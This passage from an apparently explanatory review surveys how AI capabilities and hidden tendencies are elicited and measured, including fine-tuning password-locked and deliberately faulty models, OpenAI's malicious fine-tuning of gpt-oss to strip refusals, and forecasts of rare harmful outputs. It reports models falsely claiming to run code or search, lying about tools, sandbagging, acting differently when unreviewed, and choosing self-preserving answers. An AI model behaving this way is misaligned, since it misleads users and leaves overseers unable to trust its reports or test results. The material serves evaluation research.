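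Here ℓ is the loss on the correct answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, and θᵢ₋₁ stands for the model's parameters before it trains on that example. The final parameters are θ\*, L is the average loss on new questions, and *n* is the number of examples. The difference is the information that the model took from the training data and can use on new questions.

To illustrate the measure, suppose three models each train on 100 yes-or-no questions, and all begin by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer. After four examples, Model A's loss falls to 0.1 bits per answer, which means it gives the correct answer a probability of about 93%. Model B reaches the same loss only after 60 examples. Model C trains on answers chosen by tossing a coin, so it has nothing to learn.

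| Model | Total cost during training | Cost of 100 new answers afterwards | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 1 + 96 × 0.1 = 13.6 bits | 10 bits | 3.6 bits |
| B | 60 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 64 bits | 10 bits | 54 bits |
| C | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |

Models A and B score the same as each other both before and after training. The EDL is 15 times higher for B, which suggests that training taught B the skill but only elicited it in A. A low EDL is meaningful only if performance improves, as model C shows.

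A hint can be enough when the model could already answer in several ways and the example shows which one the tester wants. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be answered correctly with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Under information theory, the information an answer shares with the rule behind it cannot exceed the answer's own uncertainty, although they claim it can. A yes-or-no answer can therefore provide at most one bit on average. A worked solution in code or mathematics is much longer and can provide many more bits, which helps to explain why one solution was often enough to unlock a password-locked model.

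The way EDL changes as the training set grows also helps tell the two cases apart. When training brings out an existing skill, each additional example adds less to EDL than the one before, whereas when training teaches a skill, the amount added per example may rise at first, because the model cannot do the task until it has learned several parts of it. If a task depends on 50 separate facts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average for every fact to appear. Learning the required answer format can make this difference harder to see, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself, not wording such as "The answer is".

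The best evidence for the measure comes from an experiment in which researchers controlled what the model had learned. They first taught it a skill, such as multiplication, and then trained it on a task that used the skill. Teaching the skill first cut the information the task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which presents experiments with EDL on several model families and tasks ranging from arithmetic to reading comprehension, reports that bringing out a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

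EDL cannot always show whether a skill was latent or new. It depends on the training method, so two laboratories can get different values for the same model and data. It applies to training on correct answers, and nobody has yet extended it to reinforcement learning. If a model had already learned most parts of a skill but not all of them, its EDL would fall between the values for a latent skill and a new one, and which label to use would be partly a matter of choice.

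### How small a change is enough?

Researchers can also limit how many of the model's parameters they train. If changing a few parameters is enough to produce a skill, training had little room to add new knowledge. Donoway and colleagues used this approach in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), before they published EDL. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of the billions in a model.

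Training can also improve a skill that nobody had planted. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. They trained only a few added numbers, which act on the whole network through fixed patterns. With just 13 of these numbers, the model's accuracy on school-level word problems rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of plain text, which is far too little to contain instructions for solving such problems.

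The size of that improvement is uncertain. A table elsewhere in the paper gives the untrained model's score on the same test as 88.2%, a figure from another research group, and its score after training 13 parameters as 91.8%, so the gain could be 15 points or less than 4. The same table shows larger gains on harder material. The average across six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training every parameter. But the untrained and fully trained models' scores on these tests also come from the other group, and differences in testing may account for part of the gap.

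Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Writing out more steps is known to help with mathematics. They also mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training. Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable parameters to reach the same performance. If familiarity explains the difference, what the training brought out of Qwen may have been a memory of certain kinds of problem more than a general ability to reason.

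### Hidden tendencies

The same approach can test for propensities. Almost any chatbot can flatter a user or invent a result if asked to. The harder question is whether it tends to do so in some situation the testers have not thought of. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, random share of its adjustable parameters to change. They then compare the result with unrestricted training:

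recovered elicitability = (behaviour score with a share of the parameters) / (behaviour score with all of them)

They expect a higher value if the model already has the tendency. The share of parameters has to be moderate, because with too few no model learns the behaviour, and with too many every model does.

Kane and colleagues first planted one fault in each of five models, such as ignoring obvious dangers or praising bad reasoning. The fault appeared only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the model's answers. Each faulty model had a matching control that always behaved well. Using ten kinds of prompting attack, the researchers could not tell the faulty models from the controls. But when they trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, the faulty model in every pair picked up the behaviour faster than its control. The method also worked on seven models that other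 researchers had built, although Kane and colleagues had selected ones that showed their hidden behaviour clearly.

They then tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma3-27b-it sometimes writes as if in distress during long conversations. Training 15% to 25% of the adjustable parameters was enough to bring this out almost fully in Gemma, but not in two models of similar size that don't write this way. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to. When they trained 5% of its parameters, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for these false claims and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Other researchers had searched extensively for prompts that led to these three behaviours, and found some for the false claims but none for the other two.

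The Qwen comparison is weaker than it looks. Developers usually train chatbots not to abuse users or recommend drugs, which may make those behaviours harder to instil than false claims about code, regardless of any hidden tendency. The most informative share of parameters also varied, from 3–10% for most of the planted faults to 10–50% for one of them, so an auditor who did not know the right answer would not know which share to trust. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a tendency or reports one that is not there. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour. A positive result does not show which situations trigger the behaviour, so it cannot show how often the behaviour would appear in real use.

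### Are planted secrets like natural ones?

Skills that a model was trained to hide may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that a password lock can rest on one simple rule, whereas the use of a naturally hidden skill might depend on context in much more complicated ways. They had also trained their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the skill easier to recover. And fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes, so more fine-tuning could easily undo a lock that was added by fine-tuning.

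They tested the last concern, that the locks are shallow, on very small models, which they could train from scratch. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned it normally and were locked afterwards, while others had the lock from the start. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as many demonstrations, but the number was still small. This answers the concern for a toy task, but it does not show how a large model would behave if a skill had become hidden during ordinary training.

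The natural cases are encouraging, since small changes were enough to bring out Qwen's mathematics and Gemma's distress, and a better prompt was enough for GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning. But researchers only know about the natural hidden skills that somebody managed to bring out, and any others would still look like missing skills. A model might also withhold an ability while testers are trying to elicit it.

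Experiments with planted skills are therefore most useful for exposing weak methods. Prompting failed to reveal Cedar's hidden skill, so prompting alone cannot show that a model lacks a skill. Fine-tuning on one demonstration did reveal it, which makes fine-tuning the better choice, although it could still miss a skill that was not planted.

How much it matters whether testing revealed a skill or created it also depends on who can use the model, and how. If users can only send prompts to a model on the company's servers, the main risk comes from skills that prompts can bring out. Counting a skill that appeared only after fine-tuning may overstate that risk, unless a prompt nobody has found would also bring it out. If anyone can download the model, outsiders can fine-tune it too, which is why OpenAI's worst-case tests of its gpt-oss models included further training. A skill created by fine-tuning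 then counts as well, and it is more useful to ask how much data, money and expertise the training took.

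## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing what others could bring out

In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. A company can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off users only when it runs the model on its own computers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), attackers could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, or to be better at causing harm, and the company could neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Because other people choose how the model is deployed, a latent capability that users of a filtered chatbot would not meet may appear once someone retrains the model.

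Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the version they released. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make a nearly finished copy as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

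### Training for the worst case

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how capable the model was compared with existing models, how much its scores could rise with stronger elicitation, and how easily an outsider could achieve the same gains after release. They compared its capabilities with the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices enough help to create a known biological threat.

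OpenAI's researchers considered an attacker who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million but less than $10 million, but who could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using the company's most effective training methods.

OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it on specialist biology questions and taught it to make better use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text.

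For comparison, OpenAI tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the ordinary version.

### Large gains in biology, almost none in hacking

On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scores about 0% because it always refuses. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the researchers' estimate of roughly 20% for human experts. Testing only the released model would not have revealed this ability. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from the browser, so much of it was probably latent capability rather than new knowledge.

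| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how (multiple choice) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

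The model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built extra training data for that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average across these tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The training achieved little in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Every model scored zero without hints in simulated computer networks, where an attack takes several linked steps. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

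Wallace and colleagues tried other methods too, including training on successful solutions from another model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live system would risk discovery long before reaching that number.

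### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

An outside evaluator, METR (2025), reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which a model would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

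The missing thresholds matter most in biology. METR describes o3 as close to High there because o3 beat the expert level on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that roughly matches o3 may therefore also be close to the High threshold, but outsiders cannot tell how close. The exact threshold matters much less in cybersecurity, where the model could not complete any simulated attack unaided.

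### When a test score caps the risk

OpenAI used its results as an estimate of the worst that could happen. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from an AI safety research group, spells out the reasoning behind such estimates. It defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound: a number that the model will not exceed, on some measure of risk, in a particular deployment. Reaching that number typically takes four steps:

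1. Choose a measure of risk, such as the number of security holes a model secretly inserts into a company's code each month.
2. Build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity or contains easier parts of it.
3. Elicit the best performance the model can give on the proxy task.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to a bound on the original risk.

In the gpt-oss study, the biology risk was that a novice could create a known threat. The proxy tasks were the tests in the table, and the elicitation method was malicious fine-tuning. For the last step, OpenAI compared the scores with o3's and weighed them with other evidence.

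In the third step, a test team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. The team's score is an upper limit on the risk only if the team is at least as capable as those people. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled, so if they fail at a task, the terrorists should fail too. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers are probably better at training models than most people who would want to misuse gpt-oss.

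The cap would also be too low if the model underperformed on purpose. Fine-tuning solves this if the model also underperforms during training, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, training on human demonstrations may teach a model human methods when its own would work better. AI and human methods can differ, as in one set of research tasks where AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did.

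The hardest condition for open weights to meet is that the deployment must stay fixed. New training methods or tools can make the same weights more dangerous, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. It proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. That works well for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict it if the new result is worse. OpenAI could repeat its tests of gpt-oss and find that the risk had grown, but it could not recall the released weights.

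### Why later users may get further

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests establish only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because when a model fails a task, testers have no principled way of knowing whether they used the best prompts, tools or training.

Their main example is a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Treating the 5% as a cap would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of at least 14.

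The gpt-oss results could be too low for the same reason. Several extra methods failed, which suggests that OpenAI had already got most of what those methods could give. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tools and fairly small training sets. They also acknowledge that more complex systems, in which a model delegates parts of a job to copies of itself, have raised hacking performance elsewhere.

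Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can, in principle, rule out misuse of a current model if the testers are better than the attackers at bringing out its abilities. Redwood Research's cap depends on the same condition. Barnett and Thiergart think that current tests don't meet it, and that public weights make it harder to meet because attackers then have nearly the same access as the testers. They add that testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state.

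So the OpenAI study can support a cap on what a limited group of attackers could do with the model over a limited time. It is much weaker evidence about what a better-funded group could do, or what the same attackers could do with the methods of 2027. OpenAI also left some plausible cases outside the scope of METR's review, including a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and publishes the result, which others then train further.

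### What a negative result means

A failed attempt to bring out a capability is evidence that the model lacks it, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the tests were to find the capability if it was there. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) express this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and define a model's measured level as the highest level at which it passes a test. They assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, so the measured level can be too low but never too high.

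Suppose that a model's true level is a distance *d* above the threshold that worries the testers. Between the threshold and the true level, the tests have a chance of detecting the danger at each small step, and they miss the crossing only if they fail at every step. If the tests are equally sensitive throughout, with a detection rate of *r* per unit of distance, the probability of missing it is:

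P(missed) = exp(−*r* × *d*)

With *r* = 1, the tests miss a model two units above the threshold about 14% of the time and a model half a unit above it about 61% of the time.

These invented numbers illustrate how much a negative result can lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose the testers initially think there is a 20% chance that the model is above the threshold. A negative result lowers that chance to about 3% if a dangerous model would be two units above the threshold, but only to 13% if it would be half a unit above.

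By this reasoning, OpenAI's negative result is stronger for hacking than for biology, because the model was far from completing a simulated attack but may have been near the High level in biology. But nobody has measured *r* for malicious fine-tuning. Experiments with password-locked models come closest to doing so, although a planted skill may be easier to recover than a natural one.

The model in Bova and colleagues also leaves out false alarms. In practice, a test can overstate danger if, for example, the AI model has already seen the answers or the proxy task is much easier than the real one. A positive score on a proxy task sets a firm lower bound only on performance at that task.

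### What the release adds

Even a correct estimate of a model's capability does not settle whether publishing it makes the world more dangerous. If equally capable models are already available, an attacker gains little from another one. The marginal risk of a release is:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases. They judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small because existing open-weight models came close to it on most of the biology tests. They had not fine-tuned those models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so fine-tuning them too would probably have strengthened the conclusion. They also treated test scores as the only difference between models, although one model might be easier to retrain or less prone to invent facts.

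The answer depends on the baseline. An existing closed model is a weaker reason for publishing weights than an existing open one, because its developer can still monitor or withdraw it. The baseline also rises as new models are released. If five successive releases are each four points better than the last, each increase looks small, but together they add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

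The baseline for hacking with open-weight models has risen quickly. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American closed models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

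K3's marginal risk was therefore noticeable compared with open models but small compared with closed ones. In absolute terms, it could already attack a small, poorly defended network on its own once someone had given it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the training data

Moonshot took another approach with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company had noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily with further training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the open-weight version's training and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

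Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, presumably because finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on general coding skill.

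OpenAI's experience with biology was similar. It had filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology material. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but whose biology data was not reduced this way. Once neither model refused, they did about equally well on biology. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it gives no sign that the reduction made gpt-oss much safer.

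Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep its open weights from extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company also argued that open models help defenders, for instance by letting more organisations check old software that seldom gets a security review. The removal did lower the marginal risk, taking K3.1 Pro from about five points above DeepSeek's open model to about five below. But the model still solves four-fifths of these tasks, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November 2026, which would let anyone with enough computing power run it.

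A released model can score far below what further training could bring out of its weights, as K3 did at 33.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computing spent on the later stages of training. An attacker like the one in OpenAI's study might not have achieved as much, because Moonshot knows its own model and has more resources. K3.1 Pro's 81% may also understate what its weights can reach. Someone who downloads the model can train it on security material again, and Moonshot's unfiltered version has already reached 90.5% from the same starting point.

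## Forecasting how often a tested behaviour will appear in real use

Moonshot's test showed that Kimi K3.1 Pro can exploit four-fifths of a set of software flaws, but not how often it will do so in real use. A few research groups now try to forecast such rates before a model's release. This is the closest AI research comes to estimating penetrance, and as with penetrance, the estimate depends on how the researchers chose their sample.

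### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to a randomly chosen query with probability *p*, and that users send *n* such queries, each independent of the others. Then:

expected number of harmful answers = *n* × *p*

P(at least one harmful answer) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses an invented rate of one harmful answer per million queries.

| Queries | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
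|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |

Deployed models answer billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries would appear about 1,000 times in a billion, although a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) likewise expect events that developers have almost no chance of seeing in tests to occur regularly in public use.

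A test that finds no harmful answers therefore doesn't rule them out in real use. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 queries would still have a 5% chance of finding none, and a million queries would produce about 3,000 harmful answers.

An average rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across queries. Two models could each give an average of one harmful answer per million queries. In the first, every query has the same one-in-a-million chance of causing it. In the second, one query in a million causes it every time and the rest never do. Random traffic would produce the same number of harmful answers from both on average, but anyone who found a query that worked on the second model could use it repeatedly.

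### Extrapolating from the strongest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, whose authors mostly work at Anthropic, measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that is refused 999 times may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The elicitation probability shows how close a failed query came to working.

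The researchers forecast three things for a deployment of *n* queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

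All three depend heavily on the strongest queries, which a small test is unlikely to include. The researchers estimate them with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall along a straight line. If ψ(*n*) is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then:

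ln(1/*n*) = *a* × ψ(*n*) + *b*

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

The researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, and *a* is negative. (The paper prints the second equation with the sign of *b* reversed.) Converting the score back into a probability Q(*n*) gives a power law:

−ln Q(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(1/*a*), where *C* = e^(*b*/*a*)

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, when the queries become ten times rarer. If the pattern holds, it will halve again to −2 for the strongest query in 10,000 and to −1 for the strongest in 100,000. That last query would work one time in ten, even though no query in the test had more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of working.

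To check the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries, then forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability that a query would produce one specific harmful sentence.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these errors involved extremely small probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low in 34% of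 cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key ingredient or similar word. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the strongest query would work more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often different instructions from a business customer would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the small sample had made such an answer more than 50% likely, the forecast for the strongest instruction was off by 14 percentage points on average.

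These results support extrapolating to at most about a thousand times as many queries as were tested, well short of the increase from a test to billions of queries. The test queries and the "deployment" queries also came from the same source, so the experiments checked only the effect of scale.

Other researchers estimate the probability of rare behaviour directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does so for a fixed set of prompts, using a deliberately unsafe model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, express one very small probability as the product of several larger ones. They generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, create variations on them and repeat. If each of three rounds kept the top tenth and 20% of the last group exceeded the danger threshold,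 the estimate would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

Eshra and colleagues' method needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often a model writes excessively long answers. But the prompts are strings of word fragments derived from random numbers, and switching to another source of prompts changed the estimates substantially. The researchers therefore recommend using the estimates to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

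### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI starts from real conversations instead. It described an early form of these "production evaluations" in December 2025. The full study is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that show each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

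For the main test, the researchers replayed conversations from GPT-5.2 to predict the behaviour of GPT-5.4. The table shows eight of the 20 categories.

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
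| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Across several GPT-5 models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

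The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The observed rate was 352 cases per million replies, 21 times the forecast of 17.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so the model and the users' messages were the same as in real use. Any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as the way it handled tools. OpenAI has since changed the software it suspects caused most of the problem.

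The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results were mixed. They had expected the simulation to predict rates better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories but did no better overall, partly because many rates barely changed.

The simulation did better against OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts from past conversations. It was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories, a result that barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. They also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results. The forecasts they filed before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

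OpenAI puts more weight on categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. This comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage, because three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe answer and the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without that category, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change most. Across all 27 changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

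The method works better for common misbehaviour than for rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations and then correcting for the bias. OpenAI is also developing LASER, which uses classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

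The sample also leaves out business accounts, software that connects directly to OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. Ordinary users can't retrain the model, so replaying their conversations can't reveal a latent capability that requires fine-tuning. But models rarely take these conversations for tests, as they often do with artificial scenarios.

### Old chats and coding agents

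Outside researchers cannot access ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs 3 times in 100,000.

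Predictions from WildChat differed from the real rates by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on these old conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, although people wrote them before any model had behaved that way. This suggests that new failures can appear without new kinds of request.

Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times larger for six categories of behaviour linked to longer tasks with tools, such as claiming to have finished work, than for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few very large errors may explain the factor of 37.

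They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. But this doesn't show that either ranking predicts real rates for other companies' models, because the researchers had no private conversations from those companies to check against.

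Coding agents are difficult to test because a model may run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the result of each command. It used 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, and gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code and records of past commands. When a model was asked to pick out the real session, it wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time if the simulator had none of this information and 49.5% if it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

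When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. Reproducing a model's own rates is easier than predicting a new model's behaviour. The simulation also suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

### An ideal band

A forecast rate does not explain why a model behaves as it does, so it is a poor guide to situations outside the sample. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to measure the underlying propensity. They start from the observation that more of a capability, such as skill at arithmetic, never makes a task harder, while a propensity such as caution can be too strong or too weak.

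One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Only a model within some band of risk aversion will choose well. Writing θ for the model's propensity and *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ for the lower and upper ends of the band, the chance of success is:

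P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) × σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ))

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the first σ is small when the propensity is too low, and the second is small when it is too high. The number *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and the researchers make it larger for narrow bands. They choose *A* so that the chance of success is 100% in the middle of the band, which makes it roughly 50% at each end. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes a standard model of capability, in which more capability always raises the chance of success.

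For the gambling question, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a basic steepness of 1, a model at −1 would always succeed, a model at 0 would succeed about 90% of the time, and a model at 3 would succeed about 4% of the time.

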